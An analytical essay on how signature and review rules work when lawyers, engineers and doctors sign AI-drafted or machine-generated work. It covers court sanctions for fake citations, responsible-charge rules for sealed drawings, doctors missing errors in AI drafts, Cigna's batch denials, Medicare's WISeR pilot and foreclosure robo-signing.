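Filings can contain false facts as well as false citations. In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer whose appeal for a client convicted of murder contained police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. To catch the false testimony, someone would have to compare the brief with the trial record, which can be much longer than a court opinion.

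### Penalties and deterrence

Most penalties have been modest. Vaquill found monetary penalties, including awards of legal costs, in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay in 2023. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court found that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them. Only 116 entries recorded a professional sanction, such as a suspension.

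Some courts have since gone further. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to end the case with a ruling against his side. He then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations. In *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, So (2026) reported in November that the court had banned the lawyer for a submission full of inaccuracies.

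At first sight, penalties seem to have achieved little. After *Mata* made the front page of *The New York Times*, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 a year to more than 360. Some lawyers cite fake cases again after being caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised that it would not happen again and then cited more. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. Liu and colleagues quote judges who concluded that lighter sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct".

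However, these judges see only the people whom the penalties failed to deter. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and started looking up every citation will never appear in the database. Without the penalties, the increase might have been much larger. Still, the figures show that penalties of this size did not stop the practice while AI use was spreading.

The recent decline does not settle the question either, since penalties and better models could each have caused it. If lawyers were reading their drafts more carefully, misquoted and misdescribed cases should become rarer along with made-up ones, whereas if models were inventing fewer cases, these subtler errors could continue. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). This fits better with improved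 models than with more careful reading, though it is only one court's impression. Penalties may also have taught some lawyers to check only that a case exists.

### Someone to hold responsible

Even when signing a brief doesn't lead a lawyer to check it, the signature gives the court someone to question. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers do not identify the AI tool. Judges could still deal with these cases because the signer is responsible for the brief, whatever program wrote it. If responsibility had depended on tracing the error to a particular model, judges might have been unable to hold anyone responsible in many of these cases.

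A named signer also lets courts reward honesty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Colorado suspended a lawyer who noticed fake cases before a hearing, failed to tell the judge, and blamed an intern. Courts can use the signature to find out how an error happened and to punish attempts to hide it. By then, though, the opponent has usually spent hours looking for cases that do not exist, and the client may have lost a good argument along with those that relied on fake cases.

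## Engineers and architects: sealing work they did not draft

A lawyer can sign a brief that someone else wrote, as long as they check it before filing. An engineer usually can't seal drawings after only checking the finished set, because the engineer also vouches that they supervised the work as it was done.

Engineers and architects vouch for their work with a seal, which is a stamp or digital image that identifies them and their licence. Except for small buildings, building departments generally require a seal on structural drawings before they issue a permit, and many also require one on calculations and technical reports. This is a signature rule, since the engineer who seals a drawing need not have drawn it. In many firms, junior staff do much of the drafting.

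Plan stamping means sealing work that someone else prepared outside the engineer's control. For example, a builder might download plans for a warehouse and pay an engineer a few hundred dollars to seal them. North Carolina's administrative code (*21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101*) makes it misconduct for an engineer to seal work without having had "responsible charge" of it. The engineer breaks the rule even if the warehouse turns out to be sound.

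### Responsible charge

Responsible charge is the direct control and personal supervision that an engineer must have had over work before sealing it. The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct* require "full professional knowledge of and control over the work" when an engineer delegates tasks to others. The engineer must:

- have and use the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, both during its development and at the end,
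- know its scope, limits and special requirements,
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that they understand them, and
- accept full responsibility for it.

The engineer must also be able to demonstrate responsible charge, which includes keeping records, calculations and drawings. A judge who doubts a lawyer's inquiry under Rule 11 has to find out afterwards what the lawyer did, but an engineer who has nothing to show the licensing board has already failed to meet this requirement.

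Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees. Tripp (2024), the board's lawyer, explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that they can now supervise subcontractors and other outsiders, but must keep records of how they did so. Tripp does not mention AI, but the change made the rule easier to apply to software because the work no longer has to come from an employee.

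Tripp also repeats a ten-question test of responsible charge by Stacey Smith, a former board member. Several of the questions apply equally well whether an AI system or a junior engineer drafted the work: whether the engineer set the criteria, can require changes, was involved from start to finish, and spent enough time during the work to understand the details. With the question about time, the North Carolina approach covers the information, competence, time and authority that substantive review needs, and the burden of proof gives the engineer a reason to do that review. As written, the approach is more demanding than Rule 11 or the inventor's oath.

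Other questions in Smith's test fit AI badly, such as whether the engineer trained the person who did the work and whether they know that person's capabilities and methods. An engineer who has worked with the same human assistant for five years knows which mistakes to look for. The same engineer may know much less about a commercial AI model, and an update can change the kinds of mistakes it makes.

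### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, collapsed onto a crowd and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long steel rods. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one instead of from the roof. This roughly doubled the load on the joints that supported the upper walkway.

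The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings, but nobody there had calculated whether the joints could carry the load. Federal investigators later found that even the joints as originally designed would not have met the building code. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer.

Gillum's own firm had prepared the structural drawings, so this was not plan stamping in the usual sense. The engineers had the authority and competence to reject the joints, but did not do the calculation. The change also looked minor and arrived after the main design work was over. An engineer who asks an AI system to revise a layout they have already checked runs a similar risk, since a small revision can change the load on parts that look unchanged.

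### What licensing boards require when engineers use AI

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, July 2025) explains how responsible charge applies to AI. It requires engineers to exercise direct control, oversee all data inputs, and be able to reproduce the output "independently from any AI program". They should give an AI system only data that a licensed person has verified, and keep records of the inputs, the outputs and how they validated them. They should not use AI for work they aren't already competent to do.

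Engineers could not oversee *all* data inputs if these included the model's training data, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose. The board probably didn't mean training data, since its more detailed instructions concern the data that engineers themselves provide.

The demand for reproducibility is stricter than anything in the rule that the guidelines interpret. The board had proposed amendments to that rule two months earlier, but they concerned the reporting of discipline in other states and would not have changed the wording on responsible charge (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, *Notice of Text*, 2025). It is therefore unclear whether an engineer who could answer every question about an AI system's result could still lose a licence just for being unable to reproduce it.

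PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, relies on verification instead. *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires them to verify AI output independently, using traditional methods or professional judgement. They must also test the tool on problems with known answers and see how it responds to changes in the inputs. These checks partly address the difficulty with Smith's test, because engineers can learn how a tool fails before they rely on it.

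PEGNL accepts that engineers often cannot inspect a large language model or trace its training data. It expects them to compensate by choosing a reputable supplier, considering the tool's known limitations, and reviewing the output more closely. Engineers must also tell clients, regulators or other affected people when AI materially influences their work. Another passage of the guideline calls more broadly for details of the tools, sources and checks in every professional document that involved AI.

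US architects have had less specific guidance. *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (Building Enclosure, 2024) reproduces the position of the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) that architects must remain in "responsible control" of everything under their seal, whatever tools they use. NCARB did not require architects to reproduce AI output, and considered evaluating particular products outside its expertise. It planned to reassess whether its idea of responsible control suits AI, and whether architects should have to declare their use of AI.

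The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the US engineering boards belong, adopted its own position statement in 2025. NCEES expects engineers to make independent checks and document their methods, data sources and assumptions, but the statement has no direct legal force. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed it on to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), with a letter explaining that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

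NCEES met again in August 2026, and its proposals dealt more with fake seals than with AI. In NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), none of the twelve motions from the committees on licensure and law enforcement mentions AI. One motion would define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document", which would state the connection between the seal and control more clearly. Even if the motion was approved, a drafting committee would still have to bring the wording back to a later meeting, and the result would be a model for state laws, not a law.

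The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The proposal would suit NSPE's members, who already hold licences, but it also addresses a real gap, because the engineer who seals a drawing cannot supervise how another company built its model.

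### A layout that the engineer could not have found

Suppose an architect allows columns at any of 40 points on a floor plan. An AI system chooses 12 of them, and the resulting layout needs less steel than the engineer's best attempt. There are about 5.6 billion ways to choose 12 points out of 40, so she could never have tried them all. But she can check this one with ordinary structural software by calculating the load on each column, how far the beams bend, and whether the joints and foundations are strong enough.

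She can reproduce all of the evidence that the layout is safe, but not the layout itself. If the layout counts as the output she must be able to reproduce, the North Carolina guidelines would rule out one of the most useful things AI could do for her. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a set of training slides from the North Carolina board, shortens the requirement to "Work must be reproducible without AI", which could refer to either the layout or the evidence.

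PEGNL would probably accept the layout. Its examples of appropriate use include having AI optimise a manual structural design and then manually verifying the result against codes and standards. But in that example the engineer has already produced her own design, so she knows the problem well before she sees the AI system's answer.

The stricter reading of the North Carolina guidelines has some merit. An engineer who only checked a layout knows that it passed the checks she ran, but not necessarily why each column is where it is, as she would if she had worked it out herself. If the AI system was set to minimize steel, it may have removed spare strength that the calculations didn't require but that an experienced designer would have left in. The floor could then pass every check and still collapse when a forklift knocks out one column, and repeating the same calculations would not reveal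 the problem.

Verifying should therefore count as controlling, but only if the engineer does more than rerun the calculations that the AI system's design was generated to satisfy. She should set the loads and limits at the start, be free to alter the layout, and look for failures that the system wasn't instructed to avoid, such as the loss of a column. She could then explain why the design is safe, which the public needs much more than an explanation of how anyone would have found it, even if she couldn't give the latter.

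North Carolina's rule leaves some room for this view. It lets an engineer take over a project when the original engineer becomes unavailable, or adopt a design sealed by an engineer from another state, if she has full knowledge of the work and control over it. She did not find that design herself, just as she did not find the AI system's layout. The comparison is imperfect because another licensed engineer has already supervised an inherited design, while nobody may have supervised the AI system's search. That difference is a reason to check the AI layout more thoroughly, but not to forbid it.

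The case for controlling the whole process is stronger when no final calculation can verify the result. If an AI system concludes that a hillside above a road is stable, that conclusion may depend on which soil samples it treated as typical and which it dismissed as errors. An engineer who sees only the conclusion might not know that the system dismissed any samples, so she needs to be involved while those choices are being made. The same reproducibility requirement is probably too strict for the column layout but sensible for the hillside.

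### How boards find out

There is little evidence on whether engineers comply with these duties. Evans reports that the North Carolina board had 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and 41,369 licensees, including firms. About 35% of the cases concerned people or businesses without a licence, which leaves roughly 107 cases involving licensees, or one for every 390 licensees. The slides don't show how many cases involved plan stamping or AI. The low total could mean that most engineers follow the rules, or that few people can tell when they don't.

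The sources of the complaints make the second explanation plausible. Members of the public brought 47% of the engineering cases, other engineers 21%, and building inspection departments only 5%. A homeowner can see a cracked wall, but not whether the engineer supervised the drawings. Other engineers can more easily recognise plan stamping, and North Carolina requires them to report suspected violations. But if the design is sound, it may show no sign of plan stamping.

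Complaints also don't always change behaviour. According to Evans, 44 of the people and firms in the 2025 cases had faced 113 earlier cases between them, though these figures leave out everyone who became more careful after a first complaint.

Once a complaint arrives, the board is in a better position than most judges because it can ask for the engineer's records and question the engineer about particular decisions. Someone who stamped an AI system's drawings without understanding them would struggle to answer. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests that investigators should ask not only whether an engineer used AI, but also whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result. PEGNL similarly tells engineers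 that its complaints committee will consider what they did to verify AI output.

These records stay with the engineer until someone complains. A board could learn more by choosing sealed drawings at random and asking the engineers to explain them. Their explanations may reveal more than the records, because an AI system could help write convincing records afterward.

Evans describes freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr who sell drawings with fraudulent seals, often using the licence numbers of real engineers, and adds that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. NCEES reports that the fraud often emerges when a client or a reviewing official contacts the engineer named on the drawing. Its licensure committee has heard a proposal to replace the image of a seal with the kind of authentication used in online banking. That would make it much harder to impersonate an engineer,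 but an engineer could still apply a genuine seal to drawings they had never examined.

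## Doctors: signing AI-drafted messages, readings and insurance denials

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note or letter has usually seen only the finished text, unlike an engineer sealing a drawing. The doctor often has many more waiting to be signed.

Doctors sign prescriptions, test orders, notes in patients' records and scan reports. Those who work for insurance companies also sign refusals to pay. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. These are signature rules, but the signature often only implies that the doctor has checked the document. California police officers must state that they have checked a report when they sign it, but doctors don't normally do so when they press "send" on a reply to a patient.

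Human review of AI drafts is easier to measure in medicine than in law, because researchers can give doctors drafts with known errors and count how many they miss. Court databases can't show how many false citations lawyers caught before filing.

### Replies to patients

Many American patients send their doctors messages through a website called a patient portal. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer them.

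Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test how well doctors check these drafts. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

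The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that doctors missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without fixing the error. An edit is therefore good evidence that somebody read the draft, but weak evidence that they checked the part that mattered. The same caution applies to the first drafts that California's police departments must keep.

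The sample was small, with only 20 doctors, and the patients were invented. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made on their own. A doctor who hadn't heard about the new vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice without a draft. That explanation is less convincing for the sick child, because only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem. It's hard to believe that so many would have missed it if they had read the symptoms and decided what to do before looking at the draft.

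In practice, clinicians often ignore or edit AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used the drafts 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in real-world pilots, where clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that the drafts often missed clinical context.

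Doctors' low use of the drafts is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the simulation. Rejecting a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong takes a busy doctor much less attention than finding one bad sentence in an otherwise good reply. The drafts doctors keep are probably the most fluent ones, and the usage figures don't measure how many of those contain a mistake.

### Notes and scans

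The most encouraging result is for notes produced by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of research on clinical note-writing software. Transcription errors are probably easier to catch than bad advice, because they often leave an odd word on the page and a doctor who dictated the note knows what it should say.

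Newer systems generate the note from audio of the whole consultation, so they also determine what it leaves out. The review found that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the clinician has to notice something that isn't there. For example, a note that omits a patient's passing mention of chest pain can still be correct in every sentence. The draft about the sick child was dangerous for a similar reason. General advice about stomach viruses may be accurate, but the child needed urgent treatment.

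In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half correcting notes. That may still be quicker than writing them from scratch, but it's a lot of time for an employer to set aside for notes that already look finished.

A doctor reading a scan can check an AI system's suggestion against the image itself, but may still defer to the suggestion. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

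This figure is a share of the errors, not of the scans, so AI may still help overall. Suppose the clinicians would have made 100 errors alone and made 44 with AI, 20 of them because they trusted a wrong suggestion. Patients as a group would be much better off, even though some would have received a wrong diagnosis because of the AI. The 20 errors matter most for oversight because the clinician was supposed to catch the AI's mistake in those cases and didn't.

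### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed denials. The software was much simpler than generative AI. Cigna had a list, known as PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

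Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Even working full time on nothing else, a doctor would have had about ten seconds for each. These doctors were qualified to judge the claims but had neither the information nor the time to do it. They also had little reason to slow down, because Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their cases and expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

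The cost of real review had previously protected patients. Former executives said that processing a medical denial the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. For small claims it was cheaper to pay. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing several hundred dollars would have wiped out the saving. Cigna added the test. The doctor's signature was supposed to protect patients from unfair denials, but once signing took only a second, the requirement no longer made small denials too expensive to issue.

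Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was one of the few who kept appealing. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records didn't show an earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's denial was wrong even though it may have involved some review, since the letter referred to the records.

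Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. The company also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. (They could still leave a patient with the bill.)

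Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX denials, but said that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Checking each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. But a list of accepted tests can't take account of unusual patients, for whom medical judgement is most useful. Two former Cigna doctors also said that the claims sent to them lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex.

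This kind of signing was also legally doubtful. A former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea, but Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with the state's requirements. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members sued the company in California, arguing that it had failed to do the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

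### Reserving denials to a clinician

California has since passed SB 1120, which allows only a licensed clinician to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer can't leave those denials to software. That rule alone wouldn't have prevented Cigna's denials, since a licensed doctor signed them. SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, which is more useful because an insurer can't easily claim this was done if nobody opened the file.

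Several states also prohibit commercial health plans from paying reviewers a share of the money they save, according to Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025). These bans don't change the signature rule, but they remove one financial reason for reviewers to deny coverage.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, is running a pilot that combines mandatory clinician review with the kind of payment that those states prohibit. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help review requests for procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the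 company review the claim before Medicare pays.

The companies can't let software alone refuse a request. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refused request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) also requires the companies to explain each refusal in detail. The doctor who made the request can resubmit it as often as they like and ask to speak to a reviewer with expertise in the condition. CMS says it will regularly audit the companies' decisions.

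On paper, this is far more demanding than what Cigna's doctors did. The duty to give reasons is especially useful, because the doctor who asked for the treatment knows the patient and can challenge a mistake, much as an opposing lawyer can challenge a brief. But CMS's listed safeguards don't include a minimum time for the clinician's review. Its time limits all push reviewers to work faster, with three days for an ordinary request and two for an urgent one.

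The payments also encourage refusals. When a company refuses a request and the refusal stands, it can earn 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the procedure in that area, less certain adjustments. That comes to as much as $500 for a procedure that typically costs Medicare $2,000. It earns nothing comparable for approving a request.

CMS has tried to limit this incentive. A company loses the payment if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or wins an appeal. It also gets only one payment per patient for a given procedure, however many times it reviews the request, so careless refusals can create unpaid work. CMS can also reduce payments for poor quality, though EFF found in the programme's records that low quality scores cut them by only 5% to 10%. In more serious cases, CMS can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

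Most of these protections depend on someone challenging the refusal. If a doctor gives up after the first letter, the company keeps its payment even if the reviewing clinician never read the request properly. Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal is probably too low for WISeR, where the procedures tend to cost more and doctors can resubmit requests themselves. But each resubmission takes staff time, and small practices have less to spare.

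Problems with the duty to give reasons appeared almost immediately. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. CMS told Zyter, the company in Arizona, that it knew of no decision letters being sent. It told Virtix Health, in Washington state, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and it questioned the company's pattern of denials. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a letter. A doctor who receives a blank letter can't tell whether the clinician misread the scan, applied the wrong rule or didn't review the case.

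Zyter replied that its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review, and Genzeon said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. The letters show that CMS was watching and acted within weeks. But a missing letter is much easier to detect than a clinician who approved the software's recommendation without reading the request.

There is less evidence about the reviews themselves. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quotes an insurance supervisor at an Oklahoma radiology practice who said that reviewers asked for images already in the file. If so, somebody hadn't checked the file properly, but this is one practice's account. According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the reviews were poor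 either, because CMS chose procedures that it believed doctors were overusing.

The pilot seems to be reducing the use of these procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted procedures by about 20%, with no significant change in procedures outside the pilot. This result could have come from careful clinicians who refused only wasteful procedures, careless ones who refused requests almost at random, or paperwork that discouraged doctors from asking.

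*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) concludes from about 1,000 pages of documents that WISeR has caused widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the warning letters, which don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. Independent doctors could best settle the matter by re-examining a random sample of refusals. CMS's audits could serve this purpose if the auditors looked at the medical records and CMS published the results.

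The pilot may not last long enough for that. It is due to run until the end of 2031, but a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off its funding, and the temporary spending law that keeps it going expires on 11 December 2026.

### What made review real

Cigna's doctors could not review the denials they signed, because they had only a list of them and no patient records to compare them with. The doctors in the portal experiment had each patient's message in front of them and often changed the drafts, but most still missed the errors. A law that makes clinicians open the file would address the problem at Cigna but do little to help doctors catch errors in AI drafts.

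Whether the signer already has their own answer seems to matter for the second problem. A doctor correcting a dictated note can compare it with what they meant to say, but a doctor who reads an AI-drafted reply before thinking about the symptoms may check only whether it sounds reasonable. The studies didn't compare these two situations directly, and transcription errors may simply be easier to see. But if this explanation is right, a doctor should decide how urgent a message is before opening the draft. That would take little time for a short message and would help most with omissions, which a doctor is unlikely to find by rereading the draft.

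Time is easier to regulate than the order in which a doctor thinks. Cigna's doctors were spending 1.2 seconds on each denial, according to scorecards the company kept to track how quickly they worked. Regulators could require insurers to record whether the clinician opened the patient's file and for how long, and then inspect the fastest reviewers. A minimum time would be cruder, because thirty seconds might be plenty for a duplicate claim and far too little for a complicated back operation, and a clinician could leave the file open while doing something else. But even a very low minimum would have stopped doctors from signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

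## Mass signing and named auditors: evidence from before AI

Long before Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, mortgage companies and debt collectors had people sign legal papers prepared by clerks and ordinary software. Lawyers later questioned some of these signers under oath, and in one case a computer had recorded how long the signer looked at the document. Auditing offers a different kind of evidence, because researchers could compare company accounts from before and after Britain and the United States each began naming the individual auditor.

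### Foreclosure affidavits

When a homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the lender can foreclose, which means taking the house and selling it. In 23 US states and jurisdictions, lenders generally do this through a court. Judges there usually grant summary judgment, a decision based on written documents, without a trial. An affidavit (a sworn written statement) takes the place of a witness. In *Foreclosed Justice*, Thomas Cox (2010) explained to Congress that the person who signs the affidavit must have personal knowledge of the facts. If the homeowner doesn't respond, the affidavit is the only evidence the judge sees.

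The affidavits came from mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle defaults for whoever owns the loan. Jeffery Stephan signed them for GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), records his testimony that he signed 400 a day and up to 10,000 a month. At 400 a day, he had at most 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Cox, who questioned him in June 2010, reports that Stephan checked the figures against a computer screen but didn't know where they came from. Without looking at the attached loan documents, he swore that they were true copies.

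Signers at Wells Fargo handled up to 600 documents a day. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found from interviews with 22 of them that most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The bank had made some of them "vice president of loan documentation" just so they could sign. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. In March 2008 an internal email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, so 30 minutes allowed less than 18 seconds for each.

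A second signature, from a notary, an official required to watch each person sign, was supposed to prevent this. But the same email set a noon deadline for signing and a 12:30 deadline for delivering the papers to the notaries. Notaries stamped up to 1,000 documents a day, and some admitted to stamping papers that nobody had signed. Adding a second named person did little good when both people worked for the same employer to the same deadline.

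A manager at Wells Fargo and her staff began reading and verifying every affidavit before signing it, in what she meant to be a two-week study of how many people the work required. Within days, senior management noticed the backlog and ordered her to stop. Her staff could evidently do at least some checking, but not at the speed the bank wanted. A few other signers also told investigators that they verified the data, and they had signed very few affidavits.

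### How the practice came to light

A Florida judge had already found in 2006 that GMAC had submitted false testimony. The judge sanctioned the company and ordered it to prove that it had changed its practices. GMAC's lawyers filed a new policy, which the company then ignored. By 2008 the employee who had signed the false Florida affidavit was running the department where Stephan worked.

Cox, a retired bank lawyer working unpaid for homeowners in Maine, succeeded where the Florida judge had failed, largely because he sent the transcript of Stephan's testimony to lawyers in other states. GMAC asked the court to stop him, but the judge refused and sanctioned the company for bad faith. On 20 September 2010 GMAC announced that it had suspended evictions in the 23 states. Three other large servicers soon halted foreclosure sales there too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing”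 and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*.

Most affidavits never faced a challenge from a lawyer like Cox. He estimated that fewer than 6% of Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it. When his group contested a servicer's request for summary judgment, judges refused the request more than 75% of the time. If both figures held across the state, servicers would have lost roughly one request in twenty. These are an advocate's estimates, and the servicers' cases his group contested may have been unusually weak, but the figures help explain why one judge's sanctions changed so little.

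The servicers said that only the procedure had gone wrong. In a statement in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, GMAC maintained that the contents of the affidavits were accurate. That may well have been true of most of them, since an affidavit can be correct even if nobody has read it. But Cox described a case in which GMAC certified that it owned a loan that belonged to Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage company. The HUD Office of Inspector General also found debts at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase that were unsupported or added up incorrectly.

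People who sign AI drafts unread can also make GMAC's argument that the contents are accurate, and it will become more persuasive as the drafts improve. If 99 in 100 unread reports are correct, the signer can truthfully say that they are nearly always accurate. But the attestation is still false each time, and it doesn't protect readers who rely on it from the one report that is wrong.

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers. More than $20 billion of it was for relief to borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The servicers had to ensure that people signed affidavits only after reviewing reliable evidence of the default and of the right to foreclose. They also had to train and supervise the signers, with an outside monitor overseeing compliance.

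The settlement therefore kept the signature and tried to supply what the signers had lacked. Training alone might not have been enough. Wells Fargo began training its signers in October 2010, but the HUD Office of Inspector General was still concerned that they checked some figures against a summary on a screen instead of the bank's own records. Someone who checks an AI-drafted report against an AI-written summary of the same file has a similar problem, because both may contain the same mistake.

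### Meaningful attorney involvement

American courts have had to decide how much work a lawyer's signature on a debt collection letter implies. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits collectors from falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson*, Judge Cabranes (1993) applied it to six computer-generated letters that a collection agency had sent Christ Clomon about $9.42 she allegedly owed for magazines. Five of them carried a printed copy of the signature of Philip Jackson, the agency's part-time general counsel. The agency wrote to about a million debtors a year for the same magazine company.

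Jackson had approved the form letters and the procedure for sending them, but had never seen Clomon's file or any letter to her. He pointed out that he really was a lawyer, but the appeals court held that his signature also implied that he had "directly controlled or supervised the process" and had formed an opinion about how to handle Clomon's case. The implied supervision is close to an engineer's responsible charge, although the court based it on what an unsophisticated reader would believe, not on a professional code. Clomon received $1,000, the maximum without proof of loss.

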